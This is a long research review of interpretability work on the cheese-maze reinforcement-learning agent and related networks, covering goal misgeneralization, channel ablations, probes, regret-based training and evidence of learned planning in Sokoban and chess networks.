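The mouse and the cheese are in the same places in both mazes, and both routes take eight steps, so neither position nor distance indicates the correct direction. A part of the network whose activations are the same in both mazes cannot carry that information, but a part whose activations change a lot might, especially if they change more than they usually do between random mazes.

Channel 121 in the last convolutional layer changed a great deal. No value in this layer is negative, because a ReLU has just removed the negative ones, so the author simply added up the channel's activations. The sum was 36.7 in the "up" maze and 1.9 in the "right" maze. The author then rotated the pair in quarter turns to try the other directions, and did the same for channel 21:

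| Way to the cheese in the two mazes | Channel 121 | Channel 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Up / right | 36.7 / 1.9 | 0.0 / 0.8 |
| Right / down | 10.4 / 6.1 | 0.0 / 34.5 |
| Down / left | 1.4 / 1.7 | 28.3 / 22.8 |
| Left / up | 2.4 / 35.3 | 32.1 / 0.6 |

Channel 121 is high only when the way to the cheese is up, and channel 21 only when it is down or left. The author labelled eight more channels this way, including channel 73 for "right", but checked only 121 and 73 on random mazes.

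Channel 121 has high values only around the mouse's position on the grid. By this layer, information about cheese and walls elsewhere in the maze has therefore reached that position.

The pair of mazes would be weaker evidence if the moved wall were right next to the mouse and blocked the way up, because the channel might then only register which moves are possible. The random mazes are better evidence because the author looked at decision squares in them, where the ways to the cheese and to the corner are both open.

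### The "up" channel on and off the training distribution

The author collected 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the training region and 1,000 with the cheese elsewhere. All were 25×25, with the mouse on the decision square and a sum above 30 in channel 121. The table gives the percentage of mazes in each group, counting the network's most probable move as the mouse's choice:

| Cheese and mouse | Up leads to the cheese | Up leads to the corner |
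|---|---|---|
| Cheese in training region, mouse goes up | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| Cheese in training region, mouse does not go up | 0% | 0.3% |
| Cheese elsewhere, mouse goes up | 34.7% | 60.4% |
| Cheese elsewhere, mouse does not go up | 4.4% | 0.5% |

When the cheese is in the training region, a high value almost always means that the cheese is up, and rarely means that the corner is up. When the cheese is elsewhere, a high value still goes with an upward move in 95% of mazes, but in 61% of them up leads to the corner.

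Channel 73 behaves almost identically for "right". When its value was high and the cheese was in the training region, the cheese was to the right and the mouse went right in 98% of mazes. With the cheese elsewhere, this fell to 33%, and in another 65% the mouse went right although the cheese was in a different direction. The close match between the two channels surprised the author. The mazes treat up and right symmetrically, but networks often don't learn such symmetries so neatly.

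These percentages come from mazes of the largest size that the author selected for a high value, so they do not estimate how often the mouse misses the cheese. The author also warns that decision squares are closer to the cheese and the corner when the cheese is in the training region. Part of the contrast may therefore come from distance rather than the cheese's unfamiliar position.

Even off-distribution, the channel is far from arbitrary. A decision square usually has a third exit, which leads back to the start, and sometimes a fourth. Up must occasionally be one of these, but in every maze where the channel had a high value, up led towards the cheese or the corner. The study doesn't give the share of all decision squares where up is the way back, so it is hard to say how surprising this is. A handmade example from Trim and Grayston also supports the pattern. Their mouse could go up or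 take the route towards the top-right corner, which began to the left, and the network gave left a probability of 96%.

So the network works out at least some of how the maze connects, since a fixed habit of going up and to the right could not separate the branch to the cheese from the branch to the corner. The dispute between search and heuristics is about how the network does this and what decides the destination.

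### Switching the channel off

High values in channel 121 correlate with upward moves but might not cause them. To test this, the author set the whole channel to zero and ran the mouse through 1,000 mazes of 15×15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. (In 25×25 mazes with the cheese there, the mouse very rarely finds it.) A signal to go up should mostly mislead a mouse whose cheese is in the bottom row. Zeroing the channel raised the success rate from 40% to 52%.

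The author ran both versions on the same mazes. In 15.7% of them only the edited network found the cheese, and in 3.5% only the original did. If the edit made no difference, these two figures should be about equal, so chance cannot explain the improvement. (The four published percentages add up to 98, so one of them is probably slightly off.)

This shows that the channel pushes the mouse up. It is weaker evidence that the channel causes goal misgeneralization, because anything that made the mouse less inclined to go up should help it find cheese at the bottom of a maze. A useful control would be to switch off the channel in mazes with cheese in the training region, where success should fall, but the study doesn't report this test.

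The mouse also needs to go up in most of these mazes. It starts in the same row as the cheese, the bottom one, but few routes run straight along that row, and the others have as many steps up as down. The edited network still found the cheese in 91% of the mazes where the original had found it, so other channels must also be able to send the mouse up. The author's list includes two candidates, channel 71 for "up" and channel 7 for "up or right".

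A further test suggests the same redundancy. Setting sixteen of the most important channels to zero in one maze changed the arrows of the vector field considerably, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese. The author puts little weight on this test. Some channels are never near zero in ordinary play (channel 7 ranges from about 20 to 55), so setting them to zero puts the network in a state it would never otherwise reach. Resampling the channels' values from other mazes would have avoided this problem.

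### A sum of many pushes

The author hypothesizes that the network contains many components, each of which responds to different features of the image and makes a particular action more likely, and that the last layers add up these effects. Some components are active for the path to the cheese and others for the path to the corner, and the mouse takes the direction with the larger total.

Suppose three components push up with strengths 5, 2 and 1, and two push right with strengths 4 and 3. Up wins by 8 to 7. If the first component weakens from 5 to 3 because the cheese is farther from the corner, right wins by 7 to 6. The mouse's destination changes even though no part of the network compared the two destinations.

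Consistent with this account, the table shows that when channel 121 was high off-distribution, the mouse failed to go up in fewer than 1% of mazes where up led to the corner, but in 11% (4.4 out of 39.1) of mazes where up led to the cheese. Something seems to counteract the channel when it signals the way to the cheese, presumably other components that favour the corner. The channel's values may also have been lower in the mazes where up led to the cheese, since the study only states that they were all above 30.

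A reader commented that this is basically shard theory's picture. The author agreed, but had not been thinking of shard theory while writing, which makes the match a little more impressive than if a proponent had gone looking for it.

But the hypothesis is compatible with search. The final layer of almost any network of this type computes a weighted sum for each action and turns the sums into probabilities. A network that had planned a route would also need signals near its output for "up" or "right", and it would add them together too. The difference between search and heuristics would lie in how the earlier layers set the values of these channels, which the hypothesis doesn't cover. Nobody has tested whether the pushes add up, either. The ReLU between the dense layers could make one push change the effect of another. One could test this by switching off two channels separately and then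 together, and checking whether the separate changes in the actions' scores add up to the combined change.

The results also rule out a very simple version of shard theory, in which one set of late channels handles the cheese and another handles the corner. A high value in channel 121 indicates the way to the cheese in some mazes and the way to the corner in others, so much of the choice between them must happen earlier. The author's plots support this, because channel 121 indicates the way to the cheese less often when the cheese is farther from the top right, the same pattern the regression found in the mouse's behaviour.

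Goal misgeneralization is therefore visible in this channel but probably starts earlier in the network. The author still doesn't know why the components become active on the path to the top right. The author's self-described wild guess is that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn about the cheese, but training stopped once it always succeeded, before the old goal had disappeared. This would be easy to check with copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

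### How far the influence of the cheese reaches

If cheese matters less when it is far away, the network might fail to represent it, or might represent it but give it little weight. The September 2024 study that used mazes without inner walls helps distinguish between these possibilities.

It used probes, which are simple statistical models fitted to predict some fact from a network's activations. If a probe is accurate on inputs it was not fitted to, the activations contain that fact in an accessible form, although the network may not use it. These probes were logistic regressions that predicted whether an empty 15×15 maze contained cheese, with the mouse and the cheese in every possible position. They were almost perfectly accurate at most layers and about 90% accurate at the action outputs.

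The probes also needed fewer activations in later layers. They needed more than a hundred after the first pair of convolutions, more than fifty after the second pair, and only one at the middle layer. A single activation could be enough only because the mazes were small. A 15×15 maze is about 38 pixels wide, which fits inside the 45-pixel receptive field of an activation near the centre. In a 25×25 maze, no single activation at that layer could respond to cheese in every position.

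The cheese changed the mouse's behaviour only when the mouse was near it. To find where in the network distance starts to matter, the study put cheese in the bottom-left corner, moved the mouse away from it along the diagonal, and measured how much the activations differed with and without cheese. In the early layers, the difference was about the same wherever the mouse was, but from the third block onwards it depended on the mouse's distance from the cheese. The difference was greatest in the dense layer after the convolutions when the mouse was right next to the cheese, and was much smaller when the mouse was about four squares away along the diagonal.

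Other probes estimated the straight-line distance between mouse and cheese. They did badly in the early layers, but at the middle layer a probe that could use 10,000 activations explained 98% of the variation in distance. Early in the third block, even a few activations gave fairly good estimates. The network therefore has the information it would need for a pull that fades with straight-line distance, in about the right place.

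In these mazes, the late layers still carried a trace of the cheese when the mouse ignored it. This counts against the simplest perceptual explanation, that the mouse ignores distant cheese because the network fails to detect it. But the trace could be tiny. An empty 15×15 maze has only 225 squares where the mouse can stand, so unless the colours varied, there were only 225 different images without cheese. A probe could learn to recognize those images and treat any small deviation as cheese, even one too small to affect the network's output.

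Empty mazes are also unlike anything in training. The generator puts a wall on every square whose row and column numbers are both odd (counting from zero), and the network may depend on this regularity. According to the 2023 study, a network trained on more irregular mazes might have no clear "up" channel at all. The missing pull towards the corner in the middle of empty mazes could therefore just be a result of the unfamiliar layout. And since no walls force a detour in these mazes, the experiment cannot show how the network combines information about the cheese and the walls.

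### The untraced part of the computation

No published work traces how the cheese's position and the walls' layout become a direction in this network. Mini and colleagues got as far as the cheese-tracking channels, and the 2023 study worked back one layer from the output. By contrast, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism by which a network plans in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. In *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, the investigator discovered the network's method by plotting its output after every round. The cheese network has no rounds and produces no partial solutions, so nobody can observe it in the same way.

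Trim and Grayston tried to work forward from the input. They grouped the positions in a layer by how similar their values were across all channels and gave each group a colour, which condenses 64 or 128 channels into one picture. After the second convolution they saw what might be the beginning of a flood fill from the mouse, with one kind of activation along the path to its right and another along the path above it. If later layers continued this, every square would end up with a label for the first step that leads there. In the two small mazes above, the labels would be as follows, with a capital letter on the square with the cheese:

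```
u u u u U       u u u # R
u # # # #       u # # # r
u # r # r       u # r # r
u # r # r       u # r # r
M r r r r       M r r r r
```

The network would then only have to read the label where the cheese is. The cheese vector transfers successfully to a maze with different walls, which is evidence against early route-finding but is compatible with this idea. A signal that spreads from the mouse is the same with and without cheese, so subtracting the activations would remove it from the cheese vector.

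The observation is weak, however, because it is hard to tell a signal that follows corridors from one that spreads in all directions over a short distance. After the second convolution, an activation depends on a patch only nine pixels wide, so the mouse can affect positions at most about two squares away. Trim and Grayston call the concepts at this layer fuzzy. Their method stopped working at the middle layer, because one way of grouping put most positions into groups of their own. They suggest that the network may have discarded useless details by then, such as short dead ends, but they did not test this.

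The network's structure limits what the missing part could be. A signal that moves one square per convolution could cover only seven squares between the middle layer and the direction channels, or about fourteen if it spread from both ends. This would often have been enough during training, since decision squares were usually close to the cheese. The network could therefore have learned to search when the cheese is near and to use a cruder rule when it is farther away. Channel 121's near-perfect record in the training region and poor record elsewhere fit that possibility, but they also fit a network that does no search.

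The nearest evidence for the order of the steps comes from the smaller Heist agent in *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*. At the second convolutional layer tested, probes identified the agent's target with 97% accuracy but its direction of movement with only 43%. Accuracy for direction was highest in the second dense layer, at 67%, compared with 25% for guessing. The agent therefore seems to choose a target first and work out the direction later. Both scores fell to chance in the last dense layer. This is odd for direction, since the thesis says this layer produces the agent's actions, and it suggests that probes can miss information that a network uses.

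Researchers could use pairs of mazes that differ by one wall to trace the computation in the cheese network too. They would run the network on the "up" maze, replace the activations at a few positions in one layer with those from the "right" maze, and see which replacements bring channel 121's activation close to zero. If the decisive positions moved along the corridors from one layer to the next, the network would be finding a route step by step. If they stayed near the mouse or the moved wall until the last few layers, learned patterns would be the better explanation.

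## What changes when the training changes

Most of the evidence so far comes from one network, trained with n = 5. Ulisse Mini retrained networks of the same design and saw similar behaviour, so it is probably not a fluke of a single training run. Networks with different training are more informative. The mouse's choices should change as the training region grows if they reflect where it earned rewards, but stay much the same if they reflect a limit of the network's design.

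### Fifteen training regions

Langosco and colleagues tested their networks in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, and success rose with the size of the training region. The n = 1 network never goes out of its way for the cheese, and the n = 2 network rarely does. The researchers were somewhat surprised that the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The n = 5 network reached the cheese in 71.4% of the 5,239 test mazes described earlier, so its success rate over the full batch of 10,000 was at most about 85%. For n = 15, a reader predicted a rate above 95%, and Turner called this a nice prediction, pointing to the published curve. He also found a few videos in which the n = 15 mouse missed the cheese, and he recalled that it went up and to the right in them.

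Some of this rise is almost automatic, because a larger training region leaves fewer unfamiliar places for the cheese. If the twelve odd maze sizes from 3×3 to 25×25 are equally common, and we ignore walls, a randomly placed piece of cheese falls inside the training region about 2% of the time for n = 1, 30% for n = 5, 59% for n = 10 and 81% for n = 15. If the n = 5 and n = 15 networks always succeed inside their own training regions, their overall success rates of 85% and 95% imply success in about 79% and 74% of unfamiliar places. The whole improvement could therefore come from having fewer unfamiliar places. This comparison puts the n = 15 network at a slight disadvantage, because its unfamiliar places all lie in large mazes and far from the top-right corner. A fairer test would put the cheese in the same places for every network, such as the bottom-right corner of the largest mazes.

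The cheese vector also works in other networks. Turner predicted with 80% confidence that subtracting it would visibly reduce cheese-seeking in at least seven of the fourteen networks he had not yet examined. It did so in nearly all of them, judging by their vector fields. The effect was less clean for n = 14 and ambiguous for n = 2, where the example he shows changes the arrow on only one square. The n = 1 network had no cheese-seeking to remove.

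Langosco and colleagues also trained a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer, and according to Turner it too learned to get the cheese every time. A convolution's weight count is proportional to its input channels times its output channels, so this network has only about a sixteenth as many convolutional weights. The full-sized network therefore had more capacity than its training task required. The result is also slight evidence that the task doesn't require a compressed search that records how patches of the maze connect, since such a search would need many channels.

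### The regression in thirteen networks

Mini and colleagues repeated their three-feature regression for n = 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each network. They left out n = 1 and n = 2, which did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. A negative coefficient means that a greater distance makes the mouse less likely to reach the cheese:

| n | Straight-line distance, cheese to corner | Path distance, decision square to cheese | Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese |
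|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.935 | −0.681 | 0.000 |
| 4 | −1.438 | −0.276 | −0.476 |
| 5 | −1.278 | −0.348 | −0.745 |
| 6 | −1.361 | −1.606 | −0.324 |
| 7 | −1.670 | −1.087 | −0.208 |
| 8 | −1.833 | −0.759 | −0.606 |
| 9 | −1.943 | −0.933 | −0.112 |
| 10 | −2.075 | −1.051 | −0.040 |
| 11 | −1.212 | −1.102 | 0.000 |
| 12 | −1.732 | −0.860 | 0.000 |
| 13 | −2.286 | −1.002 | −0.045 |
| 14 | −1.394 | −0.743 | +0.150 |
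| 15 | −1.726 | −0.663 | −0.402 |

Every network is less likely to succeed when the cheese is farther from the corner or the path to the cheese is longer. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is a less consistent predictor. Its coefficient is zero in three networks, positive in one and close to zero in two more.

These zeros do not prove that the effect is absent, because the regression pushes weak coefficients to zero. The individual estimates are also imprecise, because there are only 550 mazes and the two distances are highly correlated. By a rough calculation, the typical chance error in this coefficient is about 0.25. For example, the n = 5 network's coefficient for straight-line distance is twice its coefficient for path distance here, but the two were about equal in the main regression, which used nearly ten times as many mazes.

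The coefficient averages −0.22 over all thirteen networks, −0.35 for n = 3 to 9, and −0.06 for n = 10 to 15. Shard theory could explain the weaker effect at larger n, since training with a larger region rewards the mouse for reaching cheese farther away, which should make closeness matter less. But nobody predicted this pattern in advance, and the n = 15 network does not fit it. The claim that visual closeness drives the choice is therefore weak for n = 5 and even weaker for these networks in general.

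The cheese's distance from the corner has a robust effect, but the meaning of that effect may change with n. The main analysis discarded mazes with cheese in the top-right 5×5 squares. If the researchers used the same filter for every network, many of the n = 15 mazes had cheese inside the training region, where the mouse should nearly always succeed. The coefficient could then mostly reflect a sharp difference between success inside and outside that region, but a pull that faded gradually with distance could produce a similar value. Plotting success against distance for each network would distinguish these explanations.

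### Which goals earn full reward?

Turner's comment on the post by Mini and colleagues also compares training regions. He accepts that when n = 1, going to the corner earns full reward, so the reward could not determine which goal the network learned. When n = 5, going to the corner earns less, so he concludes that this network did not simply learn another goal that fit its training equally well.

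The n = 2 network is a useful test, because the two goals barely differ there. The generator always puts a wall diagonally next to the corner, so the top-right 2×2 squares have either one or two exits from the corner, X:

```
one exit        two exits

. X             . X
# #             # .
```

If the corner has one exit, a mouse on its way there passes every square where the cheese can be. If the corner has two exits, a mouse that arrives from the left misses the cheese only when the cheese is just below the corner, one step away, which happens a third of the time. If the mouse then waits in the corner and tries the other exit with only a 1% chance per step, it finds the cheese within 400 steps in 98% of these cases.

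"Go to the corner" therefore earns slightly less than full reward for n = 2, as Turner's argument implies, but the network still learned to go to the corner and mostly ignore the cheese. The theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues implies that a rival goal only has to fit training well enough for the network to learn it.

For n = 5, going to the corner and staying there would miss much more cheese, so Turner is right that this goal alone cannot explain the network, but his argument doesn't rule out every fixed objective. The goal "reach the cheese if it is in the top-right 5×5 squares, and otherwise go to the corner" calls for the same behaviour as "reach the cheese" in every training maze, so it earns exactly the same reward. The network didn't learn that goal, since the mouse often collects cheese outside those squares. But a goal in which the cheese gradually loses value with distance from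 the corner could fit training just as well and come closer to the mouse's behaviour.

The n = 2 network supports his broader claim that a network's built-in tendencies do more than break ties. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues also supports it. In that experiment, an agent used keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was nearly always useful, though not always the fastest way to earn reward. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The researchers suggest that keys may have been easier to learn about because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward.

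When two goals fit the training reward equally well, the network's tendencies determine which one it pursues. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The mouse chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour rather than shape, although the reward had favoured neither.

A single training run can even produce a network whose outputs fit two different alternatives to the intended goal. In the coin game mentioned earlier, the coin always lay beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level during training. Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable and recorded the network's actions and its estimate of future reward. The agent kept moving right through the wall all 114 times it reached it, but the estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether the coin was present made no clear difference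 to it. The actions fit "move right" and the estimate fits "reach the wall", although both outputs depend on the same convolutional layers. If one goal had guided everything the network computed, the two outputs should have agreed.

### Adding mazes with cheese elsewhere

Changing how often the cheese leaves the corner gives a more direct test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a version of the task with 13×13 mazes and the cheese usually in the top-left corner. Their generator makes each square a wall with 25% probability instead of carving corridors, so the mazes can have loops and sealed-off areas. The network receives separate grids for the walls, the mouse and the cheese. It has a similar design to the original maze network and also learns by PPO.

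In a fraction α of the training mazes, the cheese could be anywhere. The researchers varied α from 0.001% to 10%, then tested each mouse on mazes with randomly placed cheese. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until α was about 10%. It reached the corner successfully, so it had not simply become lost.

The threshold differs between tasks. In a version where the mouse had to choose between cheese and a dish that usually lay in the same place, about 1% was enough, and training for much longer made the mouse only slightly more robust. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin randomly in 2% of levels, the smallest nonzero share they tried.

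Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested choosing training mazes by regret, which is the best reward possible in a maze minus the reward the mouse earns. Suppose α is 1% and the mouse always goes to the corner. In ordinary training it loses only about 1% of the available reward, so training does little to change its behavior. But its regret is close to 1 in the few mazes where it misses reachable cheese and close to 0 elsewhere. A program that selects mazes with high regret will therefore train the mouse on those few mazes repeatedly, and ignoring the cheese will lose it much more of the available reward.

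The simpler of the two methods keeps a store of 4,096 mazes, replaces low-regret mazes as it finds better ones, and trains the mouse only on stored mazes. The more advanced method also makes near-copies of stored mazes by changing walls or moving the mouse's starting square. Both methods produced reliable cheese-seeking at an α of 1%, and some versions did so at lower values.

The best version made near-copies of mazes and calculated the regret exactly with a shortest-path algorithm. It worked at every nonzero α the researchers tried, where α is the share of new mazes with cheese placed at random. A run of this length draws roughly 1.6 million new mazes, so only about sixteen would have had randomly placed cheese at an α of one in 100,000, compared with about 160,000 at the 10% that ordinary training needed. At an α of zero, the method worked only when the program could move the cheese itself.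 Some trained mice also failed to collect the cheese when it was in particular places.

The researchers proved that an idealized version of this training always works. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible, its average reward is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the mazes the program can choose from. The guarantee holds only if the program can find the worst mazes and measure regret accurately. In their version of the game with keys and chests, the more advanced method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's own past results, because the agent rarely did well enough by chance to show how much reward was possible.

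For the n = 5 network, by contrast, the training region has at least nine open squares in mazes of 5×5 or larger, so the cheese was outside the exact corner in about nine mazes out of ten. The mouse still learned to use location as a guide. In the newer task, it was enough for the cheese to be outside the corner in one maze out of ten, as long as it could then be anywhere. The mazes differ in other ways, but this suggests that how widely the cheese is spread across mazes matters more than how often it is outside the corner.

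A reader of the statistical analysis proposed a cleaner test of this, in which the cheese would appear on 25 fixed squares scattered across the maze instead of in a 5×5 block. This would change only the spread of the possible cheese locations, not their number. Turner thought there was a good chance that training this way would produce a mouse that seeks cheese nearly everywhere.

The success of the retrained mice also shows that this type of network can respond to cheese anywhere in a maze of moderate size. The n = 5 network's weak response to distant cheese therefore probably comes from what it learned, or had no need to learn, in training, rather than from a fixed limit of the design. That fits shard theory's emphasis on past rewards. It doesn't show how the retrained mice find their routes, since a network could still use heuristics to seek cheese everywhere.

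### An agent with several targets

The Heist agent from the University of Cape Town thesis was trained with locked doors that forced it to collect three keys in a fixed order before it could reach the gem. In the 2026 study, it still took the blue key first about 93% of the time in a four-armed maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem.

Here, the rival goal of collecting the keys in order and then the gem earned full reward in training, because the locks allowed no other order. Removing the locks made the order unnecessary, but the agent mostly kept to it. It would do this if it had learned a set of contextual heuristics, but also if it had learned a fixed objective that included collecting the keys for their own sake.

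The channels that this agent uses for all its targets help explain how it keeps track of their order. In two of the convolutional layers, these channels' average activations followed nearly the same course whichever object was the target, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.93. In one channel, the values were strongly negative over the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit, and they rose towards zero around each object when the agent collected it. Over one episode, the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

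This could explain why adding a constant to the whole layer makes the agent go for the green key first. Higher values resemble those of a later stage, when the blue key is already gone. The explanation is incomplete, because subtracting 5.8 made the agent take the red key first in 52% of runs, and the thesis does not firmly explain why.

The negative values also explain why zeroing the activations in three arms sent the agent into the fourth. They mark an area as worth visiting, and zeroing removes that mark. After the researcher shuffled the objects among the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed areas, whatever was in them, so the edit acts on places rather than on particular objects. Zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce the effect every time.

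The Heist agent has only five convolutional layers, a third as many as the cheese network, but it earned an average reward of 9.99 out of 10. If a signal advanced one square per convolution, it would cover only five squares before reaching the dense layers. The agent must therefore find longer routes in some other way, perhaps by recognizing larger patterns in the maze. The full-sized design can learn the game from a few hundred fixed levels, but this smaller network failed to do so and succeeded only when the generator supplied unlimited new levels.

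## Networks in which internal planning has been found

It is still unclear whether the cheese network plans its routes internally, but researchers have found much more direct evidence of planning in other networks. The clearest evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 room. The agent can't pull boxes, so a bad push can make a level unsolvable. A wrong turn in the cheese maze only wastes time, so a network gains less from learning to plan there.

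In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban-playing network with an architecture called DRC. It has three convolutional layers, each of which keeps a grid of activations in memory from one moment to the next. Before every move, the network runs through the three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. The network learned all its weights through reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or model of the game's rules. After training, it solves 97.3% of new levels.

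Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses the results to guide its moves. This definition is close to the earlier one of internal search, and each of its three conditions suggests a test.

### Reading the plan

The researchers guessed that the network stores its plan square by square. For every square, they recorded the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if no box would leave it again. They fitted linear probes to predict this label from the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer. Other probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square.

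A probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time, so the researchers used the F1 score instead of accuracy. A probe gets a high F1 score for "up", for example, only if it finds most of the squares labelled "up" and is usually right when it answers "up". Probes on the second layer's activations scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four push directions. Probes given a 3×3 patch of the game board instead of the activations scored about 0.4. This comparison somewhat favours the network, because its activations can contain information from the whole board.

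The probes also helped to rule out the possibility that the network stores its plan as a list of upcoming actions in order. If it did, a probe should be able to read off the action several steps ahead. Probes with 64 times as many parameters did this only slightly better from the network's activations than from the raw board. The plan is therefore more like a map of the board with directions marked on it.

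Plotting the arrows after each tick shows how a plan forms. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, until they meet. In one level, the network first planned to push a box through a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, it switched to a longer route. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a game, the network found a way around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network did not respond to the change in two of the five examples shown. These are selected cases in handmade levels, so they don't show how often plans change.

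### Editing the plan and allowing more time

To test whether the network uses the information the probes decode, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short path, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long path.

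| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Random edit | Box takes the long route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Retargeting the mouse changes its destination, whereas these edits change only the route to the destination. They are therefore better evidence that the network represents a route.

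A further test used extra time. Here is a miniature version of a level in which the obvious first move is a mistake, with A for the agent, B for boxes and T for targets:

```
. . . . # # # # #
. . . . # # # # #
. . A B T . . B T
. . . . # # # # #
. . . . # # # # #
```

If the agent pushes the nearer box straight onto its target, that box blocks the corridor and the agent can never push the second box onto its target. It must first move the nearer box out of the way. A planner that discovers this by working backward from the far end of the corridor needs more time when the corridor is longer. The researchers made the agent stand still for up to five steps before its first move, which gave the network three extra ticks per step. To solve at least half of the levels, the network needed no extra steps for corridors of length 2, one for length 6, two for length 10 and three for length 14.

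The steady increase, about four squares per step, suggests a process that advances along the corridor. A rule that recognized blocked corridors immediately would not produce this pattern. In 200 similar levels, the agent never succeeded without extra time, but adding the right arrows to its activations let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. Extra time matters less on ordinary levels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* cites a 4.7% improvement in the solve rate when a DRC network processes the first image ten times.

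### How paths grow and disappear

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a separately trained DRC network and finds that the plan is visible without probes. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 hold planned paths. For example, one channel has high values on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing the values these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

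The filters that connect these channels build the paths. Some respond to boxes and targets in the image and start short path segments there. Others copy a high value to the next square in the channel's direction, or to the previous square when the path grows backward from a target. Weaker filters pass the value to a channel for another direction, so a path turns mainly when it cannot continue straight.

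Walls produce negative values, and the filters that extend a path also carry these values back along it. In the simplified example below, a planned push to the right (+) runs into a wall, and the path then disappears from its far end:

```
squares    B  .  .  .  #
round 1    +  0  0  0  0
round 2    +  +  0  0  0
round 3    +  +  +  0  0
round 4    +  +  +  +  -
round 5    +  +  +  -  -
round 6    +  +  -  -  -
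```

This is a form of backtracking that lets the network switch to another route. To test it, the researchers forced the values at a wall to be positive in a level where the network normally backtracks. The resulting plan went through the wall.

When two routes compete for the same box, the channels for their first directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains active. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between these channels left both plans active. The network therefore compares alternative routes, which the spreading signals described earlier do not do.

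The study concludes that this network is a mesa-optimizer, the first known example that acts as an agent. The case is good, but the network's objective is less explicit than the definition by Hubinger and colleagues suggests. The agent loses some reward with every step, yet the path channels do not record route length. Shorter routes usually win because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The competition between routes is also biased, since "down" beats "right" in a tie. Odd preferences in the cheese-seeking mouse are therefore weak evidence against search, because a network that searches can have them too.

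### Look-ahead in a single pass

The Sokoban network has memory, so it can work on a plan over several moves. The cheese network has no memory, and in this respect it is closer to the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that also lacks memory in its network and normally combines it with a separate tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. It received only the current position and chose a move in one pass through its 15 layers. The network is a transformer that keeps a set of activations for each square and uses components called attention heads to copy information between squares.

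The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not, to exclude positions that simple rules could handle. Each puzzle has a single best line of at least three moves (the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move). The researchers then replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in layer 10, on the square where the third move would end, had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The effect was much smaller on most other squares.

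One attention head carries information from that square back to the square where the first move ends. Cutting this connection had a much larger effect than cutting the head's 4,095 other connections together. A probe also identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

Search requires comparing several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the network looks ahead along one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, tested for such comparison on 609 puzzles in which the network's preference was split between two first moves. Disrupting the square of a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Cruz also found weak signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move. But the mechanism varied with the type of position, and one attention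 head mattered most when checkmate was near. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching as an explanation for the results.

Look-ahead does not always decide the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move the network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles, but its late layers favoured safer moves, and most of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. When the researchers made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

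A network can therefore contain both heuristics and something like search, and the heuristics can determine its action when the two conflict. When the mouse walks away from displaced cheese, its network may still have computed a path to the cheese.

The chess network is an imperfect guide to the maze network because it has about thirty times as many weights, its attention heads can link distant squares in one layer, and it learned by imitating the results of a tree search. A second Sokoban network trained by Bush and colleagues is more similar to the maze network, with 48 ordinary convolutions and no memory. Probes for its box pushes grew more accurate until about the tenth of its 24 pairs of convolutions, and probes for the agent's path until about the sixteenth. This suggests that it plans the boxes' routes before its own movements. Editing the plan also changed its behaviour.

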